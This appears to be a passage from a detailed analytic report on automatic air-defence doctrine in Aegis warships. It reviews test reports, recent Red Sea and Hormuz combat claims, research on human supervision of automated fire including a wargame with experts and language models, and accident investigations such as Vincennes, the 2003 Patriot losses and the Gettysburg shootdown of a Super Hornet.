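None of the eight DOT&E chapters discussed here mentions doctrine statements, doctrine packages or doctrine types. This is unsurprising because DOT&E's job is to judge what the Navy installs. DOT&E comes closest in fiscal 2022, when it lists operator training and documentation among the shortcomings of Capability Package 22-1. The documentation has some bearing on the rules because a review board takes its figures for the system's performance from the manuals.

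Ships must have had some doctrine settings during the tests, and these would have affected the results. Suppose a test crew stops a raid of six drones with one Auto-Special statement active. If a crew at sea used the same software with 12 statements written for a different region, its defence would work differently. Without knowing the test settings, an outside reader can't tell how far the result applies to other ships.

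The only tests of these rules described in the public record are therefore the crew's own checks, run with the weapons disabled before and during a deployment, and crews do not publish the results. The Navy could also load a deploying crew's package into an accredited simulation and run it against several hundred raids, some with friendly aircraft flying through them. DOT&E describes plans to assess new versions of Aegis but does not mention packages.

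### The combat record from 2023 to 2026

Combat supplies what the tests lack, which is an enemy trying to hit the ship. Officials usually give results in a form that makes it hard to work out how demanding the attacks were:

| Date | Ships | Official account | Size of a single raid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | USS Carney | Shot down 15 drones and four cruise missiles in ten hours | Not given |
| January 2024 | USS Gravely | Destroyed an anti-ship missile with its close-in gun | One missile described |
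| 7 May 2026 | USS Truxtun, Rafael Peralta and Mason | "Multiple missiles, drones and small boats", with no ship struck | Not given |
| 5 June 2026 | Not specified | Shot down four drones and, hours later, intercepted six of seven ballistic missiles | Seven missiles, with no spacing given |
| 12 months to November 2026 | USS Spruance | Destroyed 12 drones and four anti-ship cruise missiles | Not given |

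The Gravely had the narrowest escape. In *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, Ziezulewicz (2024) quotes a senior defence official who confirmed that the ship used its Phalanx gun. A missile flying at 300 m/s covers a nautical mile in about six seconds, so the gun, which fires up to 75 rounds a second, would have had time for only a few bursts.

The official declined to say why the ship had used the gun when it carried missiles with a much longer range. Earlier interceptors may have missed, or the crew may have detected the missile late. Phalanx has its own radar and can fire automatically, and it may well have done so here because there was so little time. But the engagement involved one missile and one gun, and even if the gun fired automatically, that would not show that any of the ship's Aegis doctrine was active.

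The officer who commanded the aircraft on the carrier USS Dwight D. Eisenhower during the Red Sea campaign told Janes that ships' missiles had at first dealt with most of the drones, and that the fighters had later taken over some of the work. This made it less likely that a destroyer would face a raid too large for its crew to handle.

Some attacks mixed several kinds of weapon. U.S. 3rd Fleet reports that destroyers escorting the carrier USS Abraham Lincoln met drones, ballistic missiles and cruise missiles in the Bab el-Mandeb strait and suffered no damage, but it gives no numbers. A ship can also turn hard to evade a ballistic missile, as the carrier USS Harry S. Truman did on 28 April 2025. The ship lost a fighter and a tow tractor from its hangar during the turn, mainly because the aircraft's brakes had failed, according to U.S. Fleet Forces Command.

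In the war with Iran, the ships operated closer to the enemy's coast. The US military's regional command, CENTCOM (2026), reported the attack on three destroyers passing through the Strait of Hormuz on 7 May. This might have been a saturation attack, since three kinds of threat arrived during one passage, but outsiders cannot tell without numbers or times. CENTCOM's statement on the missiles fired toward Kuwait and Bahrain on 5 June does not make clear whether ships, ground batteries or both intercepted them.

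The Spruance's total of sixteen targets in a year comes from the Navy's announcement of its return, reproduced in Seapower Magazine's *USS Spruance Returns to San Diego Following Historic 12-month Combat Deployment* (2026). OKdiario's *La Marina de EEUU confirma que el destructor Spruance derribó 12 drones* notes that the Navy did not say when or where the ship shot down each target, or with which weapons. The targets might have come one at a time, weeks apart, or within a few minutes.

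These are also statements by one side in a war. On 10 June, after Iranian state media reported an attack on US ships, the US military replied that no warship had been struck (Pitas, 2026, *US military says none of its warships struck in Strait of Hormuz*). The American claim seems credible, because a damaged destroyer would be hard to hide and the Navy has published embarrassing reports before. The number of targets shot down is harder for outsiders to check. The record here also covers only US ships. European warships fought in the Red Sea too, but many use other combat systems, so their results would be less direct evidence about Aegis.

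### What successful defence can show

Officials do not say in any of these statements which doctrine type was active or whether a crew had activated a package. The remark by the Carney's commander about relying on his tactical action officers suggests that people decided on at least some of the shots. But Fabey reports in *US destroyer commanding officer touts reach-back support for Aegis operations* that the commander also praised how sailors and technicians ashore had used and adapted Aegis. The adaptation could have included new doctrine statements, or only changes to the radar's settings.

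The combat record shows that trained crews with Aegis can repeatedly defeat real cruise missiles, ballistic missiles and drones, which the public test reports could not establish. It doesn't show how large a raid would overwhelm the defence. In the salvo model, no missile gets through until a raid exceeds the defenders' capacity, so a ship that can stop eight missiles and a ship that can stop 20 would have identical records after any number of six-missile raids.

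The record shows even less about whether packages are safe, because only engagements with a package active are evidence of that. If ships had carried out 300 engagements without a mistake, but with a package active in only 15, a package could still be wrong in up to about 20% of its engagements by the earlier rule of thumb. If no package was active, the record sets no limit at all. The real record also includes a mistake. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes how the cruiser identified a friendly jet as a cruise missile and shot it down during a Houthi attack in December 2024.

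Crews may well never have needed their saturation packages. That would support Galluch's view that a ship can usually wait to activate its doctrine, but it would leave the packages untested in combat. It may also be that some crews did activate them and that they worked well. The Navy could reduce this uncertainty without revealing its rules by publishing how many hours ships spent with Auto-Special active and how many times a friendly or neutral aircraft met the conditions of an active statement.

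## How people perform when they supervise automatic fire

The combat record does not settle how much difference the people on watch made while their ships were firing. Researchers can measure this better in a simulator or laboratory, where they know which contacts are hostile and can give many teams the same situation. For a saturation package, the important question is whether a person authorised to veto automatic engagements can do so usefully. None of the experiments below tested a trained crew on exactly that task, so the evidence has to come from studies of parts of it.

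### What Navy teams got wrong while people still fired

After the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, the US Navy set up a research programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, or TADMUS. It tested officers in a simulated combat information centre, the room from which a ship fights. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, report that even experienced officers sometimes lost their grasp of the situation. They confused track 7003 with track 7033, remembered a descending aircraft as climbing, or attributed the ship's earlier actions to the wrong track. Some judged a contact early and kept to that judgement regardless of later information. Any of these errors could lead someone supervising automatic fire to stop the wrong missile or to veto an engagement for a mistaken reason.

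The programme also found that when officers assessed a situation, 87% of their exchanges of information involved matching what they saw with patterns they already knew. When they chose an action, 94% of the time they did so by recognising which prepared tactic fitted the rules of engagement. A doctrine statement works in much the same way, so an officer who checks an automatic engagement by matching patterns in the same track data will tend to agree with the system even when it is wrong.

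Morrison and colleagues then tested a display meant to reduce these errors. It showed a graphical history of a track's height and range, the planned responses with the best time for each, and the evidence for and against the current assessment. The designers deliberately left decisions to the officers, and the display could not fire anything. Eight expert teams, built around the captain and the tactical action officer, each ran two scenarios with the display and two without. The scenarios simulated peacekeeping missions with a large number of contacts in a short time, many ambiguous.

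With the display, the teams identified significantly more of the critical contacts early and midway through a scenario, but not late in it. They were significantly more likely to take timely defensive action against imminent threats, but warned about the same number of contacts. They passed each other less sensor data by voice (*t*(15) = 2.16), a difference of about half a standard deviation. That calculation treats 16 pairs of runs as independent, although they came from only eight teams.

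This experiment comes closest of those here to a real watch, because the participants were trained officers handling many contacts at once. It is good evidence that a better display helps such people notice a threat sooner, but weaker evidence about vetoing automatic fire, because people directed every engagement. The officers thought the list of evidence for and against would help them avoid shooting at friendly or neutral aircraft, but mainly when they had time to read it, and they would have little time in a saturation attack.

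Johnston, Paris and Smith, in *Toward Assessing the Impact of TADMUS Decision Support System and Training*, planned a final experiment to test the display combined with about five and a half hours of training. Eight six-person teams would have both, and eight would have neither. The participants were experienced students at the Navy's school for surface warfare officers. Only four teams had finished at the time of writing, so the paper describes the design but gives no results. It also reports that getting trained raters to agree on how well a team had performed was a major challenge. The raters had recordings and a script, so a supervisor with only a few seconds can hardly expect the right answer to be obvious.

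### When a veto helps

Signal detection theory, a standard way to describe judgements about uncertain evidence, can be used to specify how good a supervisor has to be. It measures how well a person tells two kinds of contact apart by sensitivity, or *d*′, which is the number of standard deviations between the average evidence for each kind. A person who favours neither kind classifies 69% of contacts correctly with a *d*′ of 1 and 87% with a *d*′ of 2.3.

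Suppose a package carries out 1,000 engagements, ten of them mistakes. One supervisor vetoes every shot that looks wrong, while another vetoes only when nearly sure, so as to stop no more than 1% of the correct shots.

| Supervisor | Mistaken shots stopped (of 10) | Correct shots stopped (of 990) |
|---|---|---|
| *d*′ = 1, vetoes whatever looks wrong | 7 | 307 |
| *d*′ = 2.3, vetoes whatever looks wrong | 9 | 129 |
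| *d*′ = 1, vetoes only when nearly sure | 1 | 10 |
| *d*′ = 2.3, vetoes only when nearly sure | 5 | 10 |

The first two supervisors stop most of the mistakes but leave more than a hundred real missiles unengaged. The third does almost nothing. Only the fourth has a veto a captain might want, and it still misses half the mistakes.

The table also assumes that no single error, such as a wrong altitude, misleads both the supervisor and the system. To make a useful veto, the supervisor therefore needs information that the rule did not use, such as a radio call from a returning pilot whose IFF has failed.

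### A measure of the human share

Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, developed a measure of how much of an outcome comes from the person. They applied it to a weapon that detects and classifies contacts automatically but lets a human decide whether to engage. If *Y* is the system's classification of a contact and *Z* is whether the weapon finally fires, then

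human share = *H*(*Z*|*Y*) / *H*(*Z*)

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty calculated as −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible result. It is 1 for the toss of a fair coin and 0 for a certainty. *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about whether the weapon will fire, and *H*(*Z*|*Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once the system's classification of the contact is known. The share is 0 if the person always follows the system, because the classification then determines whether the weapon fires, and 1 if the person ignores the system, because the classification then gives no information about whether it will fire.

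For example, suppose the system labels half of all contacts as targets. A person who overrules it on one contact in 100, at the same rate for both labels, has a share of 8%, and the share rises to 47% if they overrule it on one in ten.

Douer and Meyer next asked what share a perfectly rational person would take. This person knows how reliable the system is, has separate information about each contact, and weighs each kind of error as the system's designers do. After an accurate system has classified a contact as a target, this person needs strong evidence to hold fire. Someone with poor information will rarely have such evidence, so the share shrinks as the system becomes more accurate or the person's own information gets worse.

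In the numerical case, one contact in five is a target. The human share falls below 20% when the machine's sensitivity is more than twice the person's, and is close to zero when it is more than three times. When the two are equally good, the share is 40–60%. It rises to 60–80% when they are equally poor, because a poor machine gives the person little reason to change a judgement.

The share can stay high even when the machine is accurate, if the person and the machine weigh errors very differently. With a machine three times as sensitive as the person, the share rises from under 10% to 40–50% when their thresholds for calling something a target differ more than tenfold. This could matter for a saturation package, whose rules presumably reflect a situation where the main fear is missing a missile. If a captain activates the package in a calmer situation, the people on watch have good reason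 to overrule it more often.

However, a high share does not show good judgement. Someone who decided each shot by tossing a coin would have a share of 100%. So would someone who had time to consider only some of the requests and approved those at random, if the approvals were unrelated to the system's classification. The model also leaves out time, which is why Douer and Meyer find that a person in the loop and a person on the loop can have the same share, even though time is most of the difference between them in a raid.

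The original measure is an average over many contacts, so it can't settle how much one officer contributed to one mistaken shot. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, added measures for past events, two of which apply to a single interaction. They conclude from the original model that requiring a human in the loop does not ensure that the human has much influence. (Whether the law would still count this as supervision is a separate question.)

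### Sixty students and a red light

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested the model on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. The students played factory quality inspectors and used the length of a rectangle on a screen to judge whether each item was defective. Forty per cent of the items were defective. A red or green light showed the students an automatic classifier's classification of the item.

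The experimenters made the task harder for half of the students, who had a sensitivity of 1, and easier for the rest, who had a sensitivity of 2.3. Every student judged 100 items with a poor classifier, which had a sensitivity of 1, and 100 with a good one, which had a sensitivity of 2.3. The first 50 items with each classifier were mainly for practice.

| Student's own information | Classifier | Predicted human share | Measured human share |
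|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | Poor | 69% | 77% |
| Poor | Good | 12% | 46% |
| Good | Poor | 87% | 85% |
| Good | Good | 47% | 60% |

The classifier's accuracy had a large effect on the share (partial η² = 0.69), and the student's own accuracy had a smaller one (0.15). Partial η² is the proportion of the variation a factor explains after excluding the variation explained by the other factors.

The prediction failed badly only for students with poor information and a good classifier, who overruled the light far too often. The students and the classifier together had a sensitivity of 2.0, while the classifier alone had 2.3, so the students would have done better to follow the light every time. People took a larger share of the decision and the result got worse, which is a reason not to judge a weapon by how often its crew intervenes.

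It isn't clear whether sailors on a ship would defer to the system more or less than the students did. The students saw one item at a time, for 30 seconds, and learned at once whether they had been right. A mistake lost them a point or two. Sailors are better trained, but they may have only seconds to judge several tracks, and no feedback until a missile hits something. These conditions might make them defer more.

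### Automation bias and fading attention

Deferring too much to an automated system is called automation bias. When a package is active, the supervisor may let a mistaken engagement continue because the system started it, or may overlook a missile that no statement covers because the system has not reacted to it. The students showed the opposite bias, perhaps because they saw their classifiers make mistakes so often. Even the good one was wrong 13% of the time, or on six or seven of the 50 practice items.

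A crew would see few mistakes from a good package. If one engagement in 1,000 is wrong, a sailor who supervises 200 in training has an 82% chance of never seeing a mistake. A sailor who never sees one gets no practice in spotting mistakes and has little reason to keep looking for them. Exercise designers could plant mistakes to prevent this, though sailors who expect planted mistakes may look harder in training than at sea.

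Frequent false alarms cause the opposite problem. In the student experiment, 82% of the good classifier's red lights were correct. If only one item in 1,000 had been defective, fewer than 1% of the red lights would have been correct, and a sensible person would have learned to ignore them.

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) collects figures from other fields that fit this pattern. In one survey, computer security teams reported that 83% of their alerts were false, and the share of hospital alarms that are invalid ranges from 85% to 99.4%. The paper also cites research in which people grew more complacent when they had several tasks at once and when the automation's reliability stayed constant. A crew with an active package in a raid would have several tasks, and the package's reliability would seem constant if it had always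 worked in training.

Conklin and colleagues ran no experiment of their own. They are concerned with submarine sailors who would watch a cyber security display while also tracking contacts and planning weapon shots, and they call their central claim a hypothesis: that a vessel's circumstances predict how well its crew reviews alerts. Their paper supports the general mechanism but does not show how large the effect would be in air defence. (Accident investigators have looked at a related problem, the trust that Patriot crews placed in their system.)

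### Several engagements at once

The rate of fire limits how many shots even an attentive supervisor can check. The earlier ship with four guidance channels can start an engagement every five seconds, so a supervisor who needs ten seconds to check each one can check half of them. The strict supervisor with good information from the table above recognises about half of the mistakes among the engagements they check, so their veto stops only about a quarter of all mistakes. With eight channels, the ship starts an engagement every 2.5 seconds, and the veto stops about 12%. Increasing the ship's rate of fire therefore weakens supervision unless the crew adds supervisors or checks faster.

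A second supervisor would help if the two divided the engagements between them. Directing one supervisor's attention to the engagements most likely to be wrong could also help. Conklin and colleagues propose a system that would estimate how busy a submarine's crew is from data the vessel already records. More than 15 contacts, or a torpedo in the water, would count as a high load. As the load rose, the system would show the sailor fewer alerts, in less detail, and handle the rest itself. A surface ship's system could similarly highlight shots at tracks that only just met a rule's conditions.

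Conklin and colleagues recognise that the sailor may start to approve every alert that still appears, which is a drawback of hiding the others. They would therefore keep every hidden alert for a later audit and regularly make the sailor review some alerts that the system could have handled. These forced reviews seem better suited to exercises than to a raid, where each would take time from a review that was needed. Their load thresholds are also untested starting points.

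None of the experiments described here tested one-button activation of several rules. In a simple direct test, crews would fight the same simulated raids with a package of rules active and with people approving each shot. Each raid would include one friendly aircraft that the package would wrongly engage, and the researchers would count how often the crew saved it. If crews saved it in 80% of runs when they approved each shot and in 50% with the package active, the experiment would need about 36 runs of each kind, or 72 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The TADMUS experiment with eight teams had 32 runs.

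### Experts choosing who fires

If supervisors can change little once a raid begins, much of the human judgement lies in the earlier decision to allow automatic fire. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) studied such a decision in a wargame with 214 national-security experts in 48 teams. The players acted as senior officials advising the US president in a crisis with China near Taiwan. Chinese militia boats were crowding an American carrier group, whose commander wanted permission to use a new AI system that linked all the ships' defences.

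The teams could recommend that the system choose targets and fire, that it choose targets while a human fired, or that humans do both. These options roughly resemble Auto-Special, Auto SM and manual control. The teams could also recommend various orders to hold fire, and could select more than one option. The briefing favoured automation. It described crews as overworked and defences as too slow for the threat, and stated that fully automatic operation improved combat effectiveness by 25–30%.

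The researchers told some teams that the system assessed threats correctly 70–85% of the time and told others 95–99%. They also varied whether the crew had basic or thorough training. Neither difference significantly affected what the experts chose. This is surprising because, with 20 contacts, the less accurate system would misjudge three to six and the more accurate one at most about one. The experts may have paid too little attention to accuracy, but the sample was also small. With about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, a gap of up to roughly 28 percentage points could fail to reach significance.

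Lamparth and colleagues also had three language models, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, simulate whole teams in the same game. The stated accuracy had no significant effect on these teams either, and crew training affected only GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 matched the experts' frequencies on 16 of the 21 possible actions, GPT-4 on ten and GPT-4o on nine. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more likely than the experts to recommend automatic targeting with a human firing. GPT-3.5 chose fully automatic fire about 18 percentage points more often than GPT-4o did.

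The simulated players rarely disagreed with each other. Describing all of them as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change their choices, so these models would be a poor stand-in for a particular captain. All three models are now old, and newer ones might behave differently.

The experts' choices are better evidence of how officials set policy than of how a crew behaves. The experts had time to talk, operated no weapons and faced no incoming missiles. In the second half of the game, every team learned that the president had approved the system, whatever the team had advised, and that a ship under the system's control had killed Chinese militia members. The teams then had to plan a response to China, and none had the chance to stop the ship from firing.

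## What accident investigations found

Laboratory studies leave out the danger and most of the confusion of a real attack. Accident investigators can examine both, because combat systems record what their sensors detected and the crew can describe what they believed at the time. But investigators study only engagements that went wrong, so the five cases below cannot be used to calculate an accident rate. Armed forces also usually censor the reports before publishing them. The automation misjudged a target in three of the cases, two involving Patriot missiles and one a Phalanx gun, and people did so in the other two, on the cruisers USS Vincennes and USS Gettysburg.

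### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is a US Army missile system that defends troops and bases against aircraft and missiles. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), an operator has to authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. These modes resemble Auto SM and Auto-Special, except that an Aegis crew writes the conditions for each doctrine statement. Hawley calls Patriot's automatic mode "mostly an all-or-none operating mode", with few points at which operators can influence an engagement.

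An engineer at one of the contractors told Hawley that the rules behind Patriot's automatic mode were adapted from Safeguard, an early-1970s system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Little else flies at that height, and in a nuclear war commanders would tolerate a high risk of error. Patriot works lower down, where aircraft and missiles are easier to confuse. Hawley took part in studies of Patriot before the Army fielded it in 1984. The early work suggested that the rules were too "brittle" to use against aircraft, meaning they could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. In its original guidance, the Army told crews not to use automatic mode.

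Army crews began using automatic engagement in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraqi ballistic missiles left too little time for people to run each engagement. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no losses. Hawley thinks the Army came home overconfident. It then reduced the training and experience of its crews.

*Anatomy of a Fratricide* (Shukla, 2026) describes how a Patriot battery guarding an air base in Kuwait shot down the second of two British Tornado jets returning there from Iraq on the night of 22 March 2003, killing both crew members. The battery had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and fired in self-defence. The US investigation board concluded that the jet's IFF was probably not working. The Royal Air Force's board also criticised the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles and the rules of engagement,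 and found that the battery lacked the communications equipment to see the wider air picture. According to Shukla, a deliberate pause might have let the system correct its classification or the crew check the track by other means.

These accounts leave some doubt about whether the operators ordered the shot or the system fired automatically. Hawley blames the Army's reliance on automatic mode, in which the system fires unless the operators stop it, but the point about a pause suggests that they ordered the shot. In either case, a crew that could include a lieutenant fresh from training accepted the machine's crucial assessment.

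Shukla adds that nobody expected anti-radiation missiles in the area. If one returning jet in 10,000 briefly flew in a way that met the criteria, 20,000 flights would produce two false alarms on average. If the enemy has no such missiles, every alarm is false, even though the criteria misclassify only one flight in 10,000. An Aegis review board can avoid this mistake because it writes its statements for the threats in one region and can leave out a missile that nobody there has.

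### An order to get ready

The second loss is more relevant to packages. After the Tornado was shot down, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby but leave the system in automatic mode. Hawley thinks they wanted a second look before anything fired. Then electromagnetic interference produced a false ballistic missile track. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so the first launcher to become ready fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and found a US Navy F-18, which the interceptor destroyed.

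The director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. Somebody had earlier decided that the batteries should fire automatically, but that decision had no effect until one order took them off standby.

A captain who activates saturation doctrine early with the Fire Inhibit Switch at red creates a similar arrangement. If a whole package was active and the captain ordered the key turned to engage one missile, the ship might also engage every other track that met a statement's conditions. The danger is smaller than it was for the Patriot battalion because the officer with the key sits in the same room as the people who know what is active. Everyone there also understands that a green light means live weapons. A list beside the key of the tracks that the ship would engage as soon as the key was turned could reduce the danger further.

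Hawley counts 11 Patriot engagements in that war, two of them against friendly aircraft. That is 18%, but with so few engagements the underlying rate could have been anywhere from about 2% to 52%. He attributes both losses to a crew culture of unquestioning trust in the system and to training that relied too much on rote drills. In his view, a badly trained crew turns an automated weapon into "a de facto fully automated system", whatever authority its operators formally have.

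An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley considered this hindsight bias because the crew had done what the Army trained it to do. He also doubts that the crew knew it had hit an F-18. Hawley has some stake in blaming the training, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, but the board's own criticism of rote drills supports him.

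Hawley accepts automatic fire against saturation attacks, provided that crews learn from experience when they can rely on the system and train on difficult cases. He thinks large ballistic missile raids require automatic fire, and that operators who trust the system too little could be overwhelmed. The Army afterwards taught operators to question the system's classifications, but Hawley reported in 2017 that similar mistakes still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script.

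The losses also weakened the defence. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and Patriot launched no more missiles in that war. In the earlier rule for when to activate a package, the harm of unnecessary activation should therefore include the chance that a mistake leads commanders to restrict automatic fire just before the ship needs it.

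### The Phalanx gun and the battleship

On 25 February 1991, Iraq fired an anti-ship missile toward the battleship USS Missouri. In the usual account, the Missouri launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses a missile's radar. The nearby frigate USS Jarrett had its Phalanx gun in automatic mode. The gun mistakenly targeted the chaff and fired, and a few rounds hit the Missouri.

This was not a failure of Aegis doctrine, because Phalanx has its own built-in criteria, but it is the only one of the five cases in which two defensive responses combined to cause the accident. It was sensible for the Missouri to launch chaff and for a ship expecting missiles to set Phalanx to fire automatically. Neither crew could have found the problem by checking its own ship's rules, because it also depended on the other ship's response. A review board that compares only the statements in its own package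 would miss this kind of interaction too.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air 655, a scheduled flight from Bandar Abbas in Iran to Dubai, on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. While the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats, its crew had to assess an aircraft that had just taken off from an airfield shared by airliners and fighters. Meanwhile, one of the ship's guns jammed, and the ship heeled in a hard turn to bring the other gun to bear. The situation was much like the bad day that Galluch described, but with one aircraft instead of several missiles.

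Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, had the ship's recorded data and the crew's statements. According to the recordings, the airliner climbed steadily along a published air route and sent a civilian IFF reply. An operator also attributed a military reply to it, but that reply probably came from an aircraft on the ground at Bandar Abbas. After the crew began to think the airliner might be an F-14 fighter, several of them reported that it was descending and speeding up. It did not answer the ship's radio warnings. The captain authorised the launch, and the missiles hit about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

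The investigators found that Aegis had worked as designed. They thought stress and fixation on an expected attack had probably led the crew to misread correct data.

Scharre argues that well-written doctrine would not have fired on Iran Air 655. He is almost certainly right about a rule written for cruise missiles. A hypothetical rule of this kind might engage a track that is inbound, below 1,000 m, faster than 450 knots and giving no friendly or civilian IFF reply. The airliner was at about 12,000 feet (3,700 m), was flying at about 380 knots and had sent a civilian reply, so it met only the first condition. The computer would have used the recorded height, not the height people were calling out.

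But the captain feared a fighter, and a safe rule against fighters is much harder to write. A fighter can fly at the height and speed of an airliner and send a civilian IFF code. If the crew exempted every track with such a code, an enemy pilot could send one to avoid being engaged. Limiting the exemption to aircraft that also followed an air route would help, though an enemy pilot could follow the route too. A crew that expected an air attack might have left the exemption out.

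The source of a track's identity also matters. If a statement had engaged any inbound track that the crew had labelled hostile, a mistaken label could have led the ship to fire at the airliner automatically. The phrase "well-written" also risks being circular, because after an accident it is easy to say that any statement that made the ship fire was badly written. To avoid this, a critic would have to judge the statement by what its writers knew before the flight.

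Even a perfect doctrine statement might not have saved the airliner, because activating one gives the ship another way to fire but does not stop the captain from firing by hand. The statement could have helped only if the crew had noticed that the airliner did not match it and had taken the mismatch as evidence that the aircraft was not a threat.

The lack of a matching doctrine statement can be strong evidence that an aircraft is not attacking. If a set of statements matches 95% of real attackers and 1% of airliners, and a captain thinks an aircraft is equally likely to be either, the lack of a match lowers the probability of an attack from 50% to about 5%. But a captain who holds fire for this reason is trusting the system's classification, as the Patriot crews did when they fired. The Vincennes case suggests that doctrine could be used with the Fire Inhibit Switch at red, as an independent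 check on what the crew believes, but it gives less support to letting the system fire by itself.

### USS Gettysburg and the returning Super Hornets

In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was responsible for the air and missile defence of the carrier USS Harry S. Truman and the ships with it in the Red Sea. Shortly before midnight GMT on 21 December, Gettysburg fired two missiles at two of the carrier's F/A-18 Super Hornets as they came in to land. The first missile destroyed one jet just after its crew ejected. The other jet's crew saw the second missile pass one or two aircraft lengths behind them.

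The Navy published a redacted 152-page investigation report on 4 December 2025. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's official summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists as causes too little joint training, poor cohesion across the group, and a lack of what the Navy calls forceful backup (people speaking up firmly when they see a mistake) on the cruiser. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the cruiser also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

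Shukla draws this outline of the night from the report:

| Time (GMT) | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:15 | The Gettysburg reports losing Link 16, the data network shared by ships and aircraft |
| 18:17 | The carrier's jets leave to strike Houthi targets |
| 18:21 | An E-2D radar aircraft reports three possible cruise missiles |
| 20:03 | The jets report releasing their weapons, and the E-2D tracks eight more threats |
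| 21:09 | Two ships fire at one missile each |
| 23:23 | The Gettysburg detects two incoming tracks |
| 23:24 | The Gettysburg fires at the first track, and at the second about 40 seconds later |

Air Force Times puts the two shots at 23:25 and 23:26. When the cruiser Gettysburg first fired, the leading jet was passing 2,000 feet at 300 knots and had checked in with the carrier's approach controllers. The other jet was five nautical miles behind, passing 5,000 feet. The cruiser's screens showed both jets as "unknown". Its crew believed all friendly aircraft had already landed, and took them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

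The cruiser Gettysburg had not helped plan the strike, and Shukla writes that its crew had only a couple of printed slides, which left out the plan for the defending fighters. When the Houthis responded sooner than expected, the carrier gave some strike jets air defence tasks, which surprised the cruiser's captain. The cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group. A planned ten-day group exercise had lasted only two days because of a shortage of supply ships, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025).

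Near the end, the watch was changing and the E-2D's radar was malfunctioning. A helicopter was also landing on the cruiser, so the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the engagements. Most importantly, the cruiser's IFF was unreliable. In the week before, the watch officer's log recorded an average of 11 failures a day in Mode 5, the encrypted form of IFF that only friendly forces can answer. In the last five hours there were five failures and resets, and nobody reported them to the group's commander. According to TWZ, the sailors on watch when the ship fired did not know that the IFF was not working.

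The investigators held the captain chiefly responsible. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes their judgement that his decision was "neither reasonable nor prudent". They found that he had low situational awareness and that his team could not help him regain it. They also criticised people throughout the chain of command for trusting the accuracy of the ship's technology too much. The fleet commander, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, accepted part of the blame for failing to assess how much risk had accumulated.

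When the ship fired, its crew was dealing with two tracks, not a mass attack, after hours of defending the group. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes the investigators' finding that people across the group had enough information and time to prevent the incident. The accident seems to have come less from the number of targets than from a mistaken picture of the situation that nobody corrected, although by the earlier time-budget calculation two tracks might still saturate a slow crew.

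### Faulty data and the last safeguard

In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, gives a more detailed account of the equipment. He wrote it before the Navy released its report, relying on people who knew parts of the story. He says software faults in Command and Decision delayed Link 16 position reports, electronic warfare reports and Mode 5 replies.

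In Eyer's account, one operator received a friendly reply from the jet. The ship then lost track of the jet when the crew reduced radar coverage for the helicopter, and after the radar found it again, an operator labelled it a missile. Another operator recognised the jet by its radar emissions, but reported this by pressing a button instead of speaking, and the report got stuck in the computer. Somebody on the carrier announced over the air defence radio circuit that the jet was friendly, but not forcefully enough for anyone to act on it.

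Official statements support only the outline of this account. According to TWZ, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships across the fleet, not just cruisers, and that the Navy had since spent over $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies. The Aviationist writes that no mechanical failures contributed to the accident, which is hard to reconcile with the malfunctioning IFF it also describes. That statement may have referred only to the captain's decision.

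According to Eyer, Aegis automatically queries a target before any missile launch and will not fire if it receives a valid Mode 5 reply. DOT&E's *Mark XIIA IFF* describes such a query as a final attempt to get a reply before weapons release, which works even when the target's transponder is on standby. This safeguard should catch many mistakes made by people or caused by doctrine statements. However, the lack of a reply does not prevent a launch, so the safeguard cannot protect a friendly aircraft whose replies do not get through. If Eyer is right about the software, the same fault made the jets look unknown and disabled this final check.

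Eyer also says that, under the alert in force that night, the defending ships were to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". That instruction makes sense when IFF works, but if IFF fails, any returning jet becomes a possible target. This combination of instruction and failure resembles the invented example in which two rules passed their tests separately and then destroyed a friendly fighter, although here people applied the instruction.

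### Would doctrine have spared the jets?

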